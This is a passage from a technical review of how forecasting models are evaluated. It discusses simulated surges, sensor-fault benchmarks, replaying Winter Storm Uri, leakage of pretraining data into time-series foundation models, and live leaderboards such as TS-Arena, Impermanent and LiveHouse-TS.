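$a$ is the size of the peak, so $a = 1$ doubles traffic at the peak, and $g_t$ is the shape, which starts at 0, reaches 1 at the peak and then declines. The Tuesday from the first worked example had 48 thousand requests at 09:00 and then 52, 55, 60 and 57 thousand in the next four hours. If the surge reaches half its size at 10:00, peaks at 11:00 and loses a tenth of its peak in each later hour, $g$ is 0.5, 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in those four hours. With $a = 1$, the last four counts become 78, 110, 114 and 102.6 thousand.

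Seasonal naive and persistence now forecast only one hour ahead, which lets persistence adapt quickly. Seasonal naive's forecasts are still 50, 54, 56 and 58 thousand requests. The table gives the mean absolute errors in thousands.

| Peak of the surge | Seasonal naive | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| +10% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| +50% | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| +100% | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| +200% | 91.8 | 35.0 |

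The two error curves cross at a peak size of about 8%. For larger peaks, seasonal naive's error grows almost three times as fast as the other method's.

The errors also depend on the surge's shape. If the surge halves every hour after its peak, the errors for a doubling of traffic are 32.8 thousand for seasonal naive and 25.2 thousand for persistence, which now forecasts too high as traffic falls. The operator should therefore vary the surge's onset and decay as well as its size. The operator should also vary its start time, because a model can react only to a surge that began before its forecast origin.

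The scaling factor applied to the series has to change within the context window, because models that rescale each window cancel out a constant factor, as Bishi and colleagues showed.

### Altering the input, or the input and the outcome

In the surge example, the operator changed both the recent history and the hours the models had to forecast. Many benchmarks change only the history, so they test something different.

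Suppose the logs show 104, 110 and 120 thousand requests from 10:00 to 12:00, twice the usual level. Either a logging fault is counting every request twice, or traffic really has doubled and will stay high. For 13:00, the seasonal naive model forecasts 58 thousand requests and the persistence model forecasts 120 thousand.

| Cause | True count at 13:00 | Seasonal naive's error | Persistence's error |
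|---|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | 57 | 1 | 63 |
| Real, lasting rise | 114 | 56 | 6 |

The input is the same in both cases, so any model must give the same forecast $f$ for both. Its two errors then add up to at least 57 thousand, because $|f - 57| + |f - 114| \ge 57$. To do well in both cases, a model needs more information, such as the servers' processor use, which would rise only if the requests were real.

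Altering only the input therefore tests whether a model ignores false readings, while altering the target as well tests whether it follows real change. *TS-Fault*, a June 2026 benchmark that shares three of its five authors with the October proposal, always leaves the target unchanged. It compares 21 models on six energy and weather datasets, with four kinds of fault at five levels of difficulty.

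One kind of simulated fault adds a short spike, burst or temporary shift and also distorts its timing. It raised the median squared error by no more than 18% for any model and hardly changed the models' ranking. Another kind rewrites the trend, level and seasonal pattern near the end of the history and removes blocks of readings around the change. The median increase under this fault was 9% for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and about 87,000% for the pretrained model TimesFM. Across all four kinds of fault, models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.544.

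*TS-Fault* concludes that pretrained models are accurate but fragile. The fragility result needs a narrower reading, because the benchmark shows the models a new regime but scores their forecasts against the old one. A model that follows the change is therefore penalized, while a model that always forecasts the same constant has the same error with and without the fault. If the regime had really changed, the ranking could have been very different.

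TTFBench adds trends, seasonal patterns, regime changes and noise to the test data but leaves the training data unchanged. *DBCM* (2026) uses it to test a module that adapts a trained forecaster during testing. The module lowered the average squared error of two models by 5–6%.

### A benchmark of sensor faults

Altering only the input is the right way to simulate faulty measurements. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, May 2026) introduced SensorFault-Bench, which covers air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine's power output, measurements from an electricity transformer, and the occupancy of 862 stretches of road in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every model reads 96 hours of data. The air quality and wind power tasks forecast one series six hours ahead, and the transformer and road tasks forecast all series 96 hours ahead.

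The benchmark applies eight faults, one at a time. Four distort values (drift, a weakened signal, noise and spikes), two stretch or compress time, and two remove information by freezing a sensor or deleting readings. For each test window, the benchmark draws a severity between 0 and 1 at random. At full severity, a spike is 7.5 standard deviations high and a gap covers half the window. Degradation under fault $p$ is the ratio of squared errors,

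$$D_p = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

and the headline score is the highest of the eight ratios. The results for road occupancy were:

| Model | Error on clean data | Worst degradation | Error under its worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.68 | 0.759 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.27 | 0.728 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.91 | 1.150 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 1.29 | 0.814 |
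| DLinear | 0.684 | 1.18 | 0.806 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 1.28 | 0.932 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.21 | 1.537 |

PatchTST is the most accurate on clean data, DLinear loses the smallest share of its accuracy, and ModernTCN has the lowest error under its worst fault. The last column is the most useful for an operator who expects faults, because a poor model can have a low ratio just because its error on clean data is already high, as with seasonal naive.

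Chronos-2, the only pretrained model in the test, had the largest degradation on the transformer data. On the wind turbine and air-quality data its degradation was low, but its error on clean data was about the same as persistence's or slightly higher. The 96-hour context may have hurt its results, since pretrained models did much better with longer windows on the Alipay data.

Versions of the same model can react very differently to the same fault. The researchers trained PatchTST on the Beijing data three times with different random seeds. Its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but its worst degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. In the second run, the settings search had chosen a version that reacted strongly to spikes. Fourteen versions in that run were within 3% of the best validation score. Four of them were most vulnerable to spikes, with an average degradation of 2.39, and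 the other ten were most vulnerable to noise, with an average of 1.33. An operator can tell these two groups apart by simulating a spike, but not by comparing clean error alone.

Adding a method that rescales each window raised the average degradation on all four datasets in every run. This is probably because a drifting or frozen sensor distorts the window's mean and standard deviation, which in turn distorts every rescaled value and the forecast.

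### Replaying Winter Storm Uri

An operator can also replay a recorded disaster hour by hour, giving the model only the data available at each forecast origin. The replay has a realistic shape because the disaster happened, but its severity is fixed.

Zhao and colleagues cite Winter Storm Uri, which reached Texas on 13 February 2021, as one of the failures that ordinary tests miss. According to *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events* (2022), the grid operator ERCOT declared an energy emergency just after midnight on 15 February, and by nine that morning more than 50 gigawatts of supply, about 40% of the maximum, was wholly or partly unavailable. *A Preliminary Study on the Role of Energy Storage and Load Rationing* (2021) reports demand of 69 gigawatts and three days of outages that cut supply to customers by more than 20 gigawatts at their peak. Wu, Zheng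 and colleagues count 4.5 million customer interruptions in *An Open-source Extendable Model and Corrective Measure Assessment of the 2021 Texas* (2021).

The records of such an event can understate demand. *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024) notes that ERCOT served less electricity than customers wanted. If ERCOT cut off 20 gigawatts when demand was 69, its records would show 49, and a replay would score a perfect forecast of demand as 20 gigawatts too high. The analyst can stop scoring at the first cut or estimate the missing demand, for example from temperatures. Similarly, a web service's logs may omit requests that arrived while its servers were down.

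The demand forecast was only part of what went wrong. Much of the shortage came from power stations that failed in the cold, so replaying the decisions requires a model of the whole system. Wu and colleagues released an open-source model of the Texas grid that researchers can use to test whether other measures would have reduced the blackout.

A replay is fair only if the event is absent from the training data. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) trained a model of Texas demand on 2018–2022, which includes Uri, and tested it on 2024–2025. The average error was 1.18%, and on extreme hours their combined model had an error 20.7% lower than the better of its two parts. The test period included an Arctic outbreak and a cold snap, so the result is some evidence of performance in later cold weather, but it does not show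 how the model would have done in February 2021. The model may even have learned to associate extreme cold with low demand, because the training data include the hours when ERCOT was cutting supply.

If the history contains several events, the analyst can leave out one at a time. For a service with five surges in two years, the analyst trains the model five times, each time leaving out one surge and any training window that overlaps it, and then tests the model on the excluded surge. This tests whether training on four surges helps the model forecast a fifth. Like cross-validation, this method lets the model learn from data recorded after the event, so a stricter version trains only on earlier data. In that version, the model tested on the first surge has not been trained on any surges.

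Replaying a yearly peak is an easier test, because a model may have seen earlier peaks. In *TopoPrimer*, Zetlin, Moharreri and Safi (2026) tested models at Apple on the sharpest four weeks of annual demand across 307,818 series. The mean absolute error rose by 48% for XGBoost, 46% for the linear model DLinear and 50% for Chronos used without further training, but by only 12% for a Transformer trained on full yearly cycles of the same data. Part of each increase may come from higher demand rather than worse forecasts, but that does not explain the gap between the models. Testing the Transformer on an unfamiliar peak would require leaving earlier peaks out of its training data.

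### Realism, tuning and probability

A simulated event may be one that could never happen. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) criticises financial stress tests that shock one asset class and leave the others unchanged, and instead builds scenarios that fit the historical dependence between risk factors. The same problem can arise when testing a model that takes both request counts and response times as inputs, because a surge that triples requests without slowing the database is probably impossible.

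The size of a change can be unrealistic too. In *TS-Fault*, the average squared error of the persistence forecast rose from 1.2 to 129.5, which means its typical error grew about tenfold. Some of the faults must have moved the last reading very far outside its normal range.

Zhao and colleagues answer that a scenario is realistic if it has the structure of a real failure, whether or not it happened, and that disasters are too rare to provide enough test cases. The argument from rarity is strong, but the claim about realism needs evidence that models rank the same way in simulated and recorded events. Windmann and colleagues recommend making this comparison before relying on their scores for a particular system. The web service can measure how fast its past surges rose and decayed, use those values in the operator, and increase only the peak beyond past levels.

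Developers may also tune a model to the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing the operator but holding back some combinations of parameters. With five settings each for onset, peak and decay, a benchmark could keep 25 of the 125 combinations secret. This stops a model from memorising the test cases, but a model trained on the other 100 has still learned the kind of surge the operator produces. A stronger check holds back whole types of event. SensorFault-Bench provides seven kinds of fault for training that differ from the eight it scores. Training on the seven reduced degradation on the road data in all three runs, but increased it in some runs on the air-quality and wind data.

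Finally, a stress test does not measure how likely its scenario is. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) estimated how often to expect an event like Uri by combining 17 years of electricity records with about 70 years of climate data, a long enough record to fit an extreme-value distribution. Few web services have a comparably long record. If a service has had no surge of a given size in two years, and such surges arrive at random, the data rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year with 95% confidence.

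That may still be enough to choose a model. In the example with the slowly fading surge, persistence's average error is 27.3 thousand requests lower than seasonal naive's when traffic doubles and 1.75 thousand higher in an ordinary four-hour period. Persistence therefore has the lower average error overall only if such surges occur in more than 6% of periods, or about 130 times a year. Even the highest rate consistent with the data is below that, so seasonal naive is the better choice on average error. An operator whose servers would fail completely during a single missed surge might still prefer persistence because it adapts.

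## Pretrained forecasters and live benchmarks

A backtest controls which data a model receives at each origin, but not what the model learned before the test. Suppose the operator of the web service backtests a forecaster released in October 2026 on the service's traffic from 2025. Even if the code correctly hides every value after each origin, the model's parameters can still contain information about 2025, because its developer may have trained it on other data from that year. Models that the operator fits at each origin lack this advantage, so the comparison can favour the pretrained model.

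### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the pretraining data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it did not but included other series that the same events affected on the same dates.

One study traced 401 datasets through 22 models published up to January 2026 to see how common direct leakage could be. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer and supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are hard to find because archives rename, rescale and resample copied data. For example, one set of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL"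 in a third.

Indirect leakage can be large when the series move together. In an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast 2024 ridership on the Madrid metro without any metro data. Its MAE was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and roads ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when those data continued through the test period.

Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where few were. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 through 2020. One version's index data stopped in December 2019, and the other's continued through December 2020. The extra year of index data made up less than 1% of the training observations. Up to 1 May, the second version had an MAE of about 190, against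 217 for the first, and was more accurate in eight of ten runs. After that, the two were equally accurate.

After training on the collapses of seven indices, the network gives a collapse more weight when the recent history looks similar, even if it has no date information. Nobody forecasting in February 2020 could have had data on those collapses. This example covers only one event and one test series.

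The operator's own logs are private, so direct leakage is unlikely. But a news story that caused a surge on the service may also have raised Wikipedia page views that day, and those are public.

### How much leakage helps

The evidence on released models is mixed. Aksu and colleagues compared the original Moirai, whose pretraining data overlapped with their GIFT-Eval benchmark, with versions they pretrained without the overlapping data. The original scored better on most of the affected datasets, and its advantage grew with the forecast horizon.

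Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found no such advantage for Chronos on daily rainfall. Chronos's public training files contain the records of some US rain gauges but not those of other gauges in the same national network. The researchers checked this value by value for 300 test windows and kept the 299 that matched. Chronos's forecasts were slightly worse for the gauges in its training data than for the others. The same was true of five models from other families whose published corpora list neither group, which suggests that those gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers estimated that any advantage from having seen the gauges was at most 5–6% of Chronos's loss. The study could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5% or more, so a small benefit remains possible.

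Repetition probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues also planted copies of rainfall records in a training set and counted how many times a model had to train on a record before it forecast that record unusually well. A Chronos model with 46 million parameters needed about 20 exposures. A larger Chronos and the first TimesFM needed 8 to 10, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. Each day of these rainfall records had appeared about once in Chronos's original pretraining. TimesFM also forecast records better after training only on near-copies of them, so indirect leakage is a greater concern for that family.

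Popular benchmark datasets are more likely than rain gauge records to end up in a pretrained model's training data. Copies circulate under several names and at several frequencies, and a developer who gathers many archives may include every copy.

### Cut-off dates, private data and recorded forecasts

| Defence | Direct leakage | Indirect leakage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only on dates after every model's training data end | Prevented | Prevented | The test period is short and starts again with each new model |
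| Test on unpublished data | Prevented until publication | Possible | Outsiders cannot check the result |
| Record forecasts before the outcomes exist | Prevented | Prevented | Evidence arrives only as time passes |

A cut-off works only if it comes after the training data of the newest model in the comparison. If a developer does not say when a model's training data end, the model's release date is a safe substitute, because the model cannot have been trained on later data.

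*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) shows how little test data such a cut-off can leave. The study forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) four days ahead in nine Nordic price zones. It compared Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral with two models that were not pretrained, a SARIMA model and a machine-learning model. Timestral came out on 15 October 2026, and its repository lists neither its training data nor a cut-off date, so the clean test began on 16 October and had 14 daily origins. A second test used 361 origins from 2025, where contamination was possible.

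| | 2025 | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Daily origins | 361 | 14 |
| Lead of the pretrained models (percentage points of error) | 0.95–1.35 | 0.73–1.33 |
| Smallest lead the test could reliably detect | 0.41 | 2.99 |

Nicolaysen fixed the detection limits and the analysis before running any pretrained model, and reported all six comparisons after the release as "not determined". The rule was strict, since four of the six differences were significant by the usual test. By the study's formula, detecting a lead of one percentage point would take about 69 daily origins, or ten weeks.

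The study also subtracted the lead after the release from the lead in 2025. If contamination had helped, the 2025 lead should be larger. The difference ranged from −0.08 to 0.39 points and was never significant. The comparison with models that had no pretraining is essential because the later period may be easier or harder to forecast. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010–2014, by about twice the gap they were trying to measure. Anyone comparing only Chronos's accuracy before and after its release would have mistaken this change in the weather for an effect of pretraining.

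Private test data prevent leakage only while they stay private. QuitoBench drew on Alipay traffic that no public corpus contained, and Xue and colleagues argue that this rules out both direct and indirect leakage. The argument is convincing for direct leakage but too strong for indirect leakage, because Chinese holidays and news events also shape public series. Xue and colleagues released the data in March 2026, so developers can train later models on them. Zhao and colleagues call cut-offs and private test sets reactive for this reason, and prefer simulated events that no model has seen.

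Recording forecasts before the outcomes are known prevents anyone from changing the settings in response to those outcomes, which a cut-off date alone does not. Nicolaysen computed the 14 post-release forecasts after the outcomes were known, so only the preregistration prevented such a change.

Meyer and several of the same colleagues built *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform that enforces this for 186 energy series. In each round, every model receives the latest history, and registration closes before the next value appears, which leaves less than 15 minutes for 15-minute data. The platform also keeps dated copies of the data, so later corrections cannot enter a model's input.

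To fill the leaderboard, the platform's developers ran 2025 retrospectively, entering each model from its release date, so the published ranking does not yet come from recorded forecasts. Models earned Elo ratings, as in chess, where a win against a stronger opponent counts for more. Chronos-2 had 1,289 points, TiRex 1,270, Moirai 2.0 1,263 and seasonal naive 922. On the usual Elo scale, Chronos-2 would beat Moirai 2.0 in 54% of rounds and seasonal naive in 89%.

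The 95% intervals of the leading models overlap, but they do not measure how much a rating would change in another year, which is what an operator needs to know. The developers computed them by replaying the same rounds in random order, so they measure only how much a rating depends on the order. A model with 5,090 rounds has an interval about as wide as one with 1,150. Chronos-2 entered only in mid-October, so its rating covers one autumn and the start of a winter.

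### Impermanent

Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, introduced a live benchmark in March 2026 that forecasts activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Its data come from GH Archive, a public log of events on the site. Each cycle works as follows:

1. For the 400 projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks), count four kinds of event: new stars, reported issues, proposed changes and uploads of code. The counts are hourly, daily, weekly and monthly.
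2. Fix a cut-off and give every model the history up to it, at most 1,024 hours, 512 days, 114 weeks or 24 months.
3. Have each model forecast the next 24 hours, 7 days or month, with nine quantiles for each step. (For weekly counts, the paper gives the horizon as one week in one place and four in another.)
4. When the outcomes arrive, compute the MASE and the CRPS, and divide each by the score of a forecast that is always zero.
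5. Move the cut-off forward by one horizon and repeat. The newest cut-off stays out of the results because its data may be incomplete.

The first cut-off was 1 October 2025 for monthly counts, 4 January 2026 for daily and weekly counts, and 8 February 2026 for hourly counts. Chronos-2 became public later in October 2025, so its first monthly forecast was almost certainly computed after the monthly cut-off.

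The ranking covers results up to 12 February 2026. The first two numeric columns give the median score relative to the all-zero forecast, and the others give the average rank among eleven models.

| Model | MASE ratio | CRPS ratio | MASE rank | CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 2.98 | 2.04 |
| TiRex | 0.76 | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 4.17 |
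| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 2.95 | 5.39 | 9.50 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.16 | 2.26 | 7.84 | 5.84 |

The four pretrained models took the top four places. TimesFM led clearly on CRPS, but three models were practically tied on MASE rank. No model had a better median CRPS than the all-zero forecast, probably because many of the series contain long stretches with almost no events.

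Garza and colleagues expect the ranking to change as more cut-offs accumulate. The ranking in their paper uses at most about five cut-offs per frequency, and they report no later ranking. A benchmark that appeared in August provides evidence on how live rankings change.

### LiveHouse-TS

*LiveHouse-TS* collects 17 public data feeds, including weather, river flow, bitcoin prices, Wikipedia page views and shared bikes in New York. It compares eight pretrained models with four classical ones. The main results cover June 2026 and use only ten of the feeds, because the other seven had gaps.

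Models join a live benchmark at different times, so their average errors cover different conditions. In the invented year with three disturbed months, model A's error averages 15 thousand requests. If model B joins after the last disturbed month and averages 12 thousand, it looks better than A, even though A averaged only 10 thousand in the months after B joined.

LiveHouse-TS scores a model only on outcomes that appear after the model joined, and it compares two models only on forecasts that both made. For each shared forecast, a model gets half a point for the lower squared error and half a point for the lower CRPS. The benchmark averages these points within each feed and then across feeds, so that a feed with frequent updates does not dominate. A comparison counts only if the two models share at least 30 forecasts, from five feeds and over seven days. A model with fewer than three opponents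 that meet this threshold stays "provisional".

The rules are fair to late joiners, but seven days cover only one weekly cycle. Counting wins also ignores the size of errors. In the invented year, model A wins nine of the twelve months, so it would rank above model B even though B's average error is 10% lower. An operator worried about surges should also look at the size of the errors.

The benchmark measures a model's stability over time as the sample standard deviation of its scores in successive periods. Lower values are better, but they don't indicate accuracy. A model with an error of 5 every day gets a perfect 0, while one whose error alternates between 1 and 3 over four days gets 1.15. A second measure uses Kendall's tau to test whether a model's forecasts for the same moment improve as that moment approaches.

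Live rankings differed sharply from static ones. On three static leaderboards, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, Chronos-2 came first by CRPS, followed by TiRex and TimesFM 2.5. In the live June results, Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 led by CRPS, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 ranked at the bottom of the eight pretrained models. Moirai 2.0 also ranked first for stability.

The detailed scores cast doubt on this reversal. The table compares the percentage errors of the point forecasts with the CRPS on three feeds.

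| Feed | Chronos-2: error | Chronos-2: CRPS | Moirai 2.0: error | Moirai 2.0: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 1.0% | 0.112 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| Flow of the Potomac river | 0.9% | 0.139 | 0.9% | 0.008 |
| Temperature at San Francisco airport | 4.3% | 0.438 | 3.1% | 0.028 |

The two models' point forecasts are similarly accurate, yet Chronos-2's CRPS is 14 to 17 times as high. On these feeds, CRPS is similarly high for TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and the four classical models, and low for the other pretrained models. This clean split suggests that the two groups were scored on different scales or over different dates. The stability scores split in the same way on several feeds. RMSE shows no such gap, and TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2 and TiRex took the top three places by RMSE in June, much as they do on the static leaderboards.

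The reversal is also absent from a later snapshot in the same paper. In that snapshot's CRPS ranking, Chronos-2 won 63% of its comparisons, TiRex 62% and Moirai 2.0 55%. The top two models are again in the same order as on the static leaderboards.

From week 27 to week 30, the lead in the weekly CRPS rankings alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS, a forecaster built on a model for tabular data. Such changes are expected when several models have similar accuracy and each ranking uses only one week of data, so they do not show that any model got better or worse.

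LiveHouse-TS also plots forecasts for four feeds, where several models made the same mistakes:

- **Oversmoothing:** For wave height at an ocean buoy, the forecasts of Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex flattened out while the waves kept rising and falling.
- **Underestimated rises:** When fine-particle pollution in Shanghai jumped, TiRex, TabPFN-TS, Chronos-Bolt and Sundial caught the upward trend late and forecast too little at first.
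- **Late adaptation:** When the flow of the Potomac dropped quickly, all the highlighted models kept forecasting too much water.

These are four selected examples, so the forecaster's dilemma may apply to them. The similarity of the errors still matters to an operator, because if four models all predict a quiet day tomorrow, that is much weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be, and averaging their forecasts will not remove an error they share.

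### How long live evidence takes

Live tests are slow, and models change quickly. Three different models led fev-bench between August and November 2026. A live comparison of all three can't begin until the last one is released, and in a case like the Nordic one it would then need ten weeks to detect a lead of one percentage point. By then, another model may have taken the lead.

Ten weeks also cover only one season. If the web service averages three unannounced surges a year, at random times, there is a 56% chance that none falls in the period. A live benchmark can't test a model on a surge, a holiday or an outage that did not occur. A full year of live results would cover each season once, but most operators will have replaced their model before then.

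Live data have faults that cleaned archives hide. LiveHouse-TS set aside seven feeds, and one of Nicolaysen's nine zones had the same carbon intensity in every hour of the fortnight, so nearly every model forecast it perfectly. Another zone was missing more than half of its hourly values, and Nicolaysen had to fill them in.

The existing live benchmarks cover energy, GitHub activity and a range of public feeds, but none contains the operator's own traffic. The operator can keep a private live record by saving each candidate's forecast every midnight, alongside the forecast in use. This takes little computing time with a pretrained model. On a laptop processor, one set of four-day forecasts for all nine Nordic zones took 0.14 seconds with the smallest Timestral and 1.8 seconds with the largest. Nicolaysen began such a daily log in November 2026 and will analyse it with code fixed in advance.

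The record is most useful alongside a long backtest. The backtest has enough data to rank the models, and the record shows whether a pretrained model's lead over a model fitted only on the operator's data shrinks on new outcomes. If the lead was 10% in the backtest and is close to zero after three months, contamination or a change in the traffic could explain the drop. In either case, the operator should stop relying on the backtest lead.
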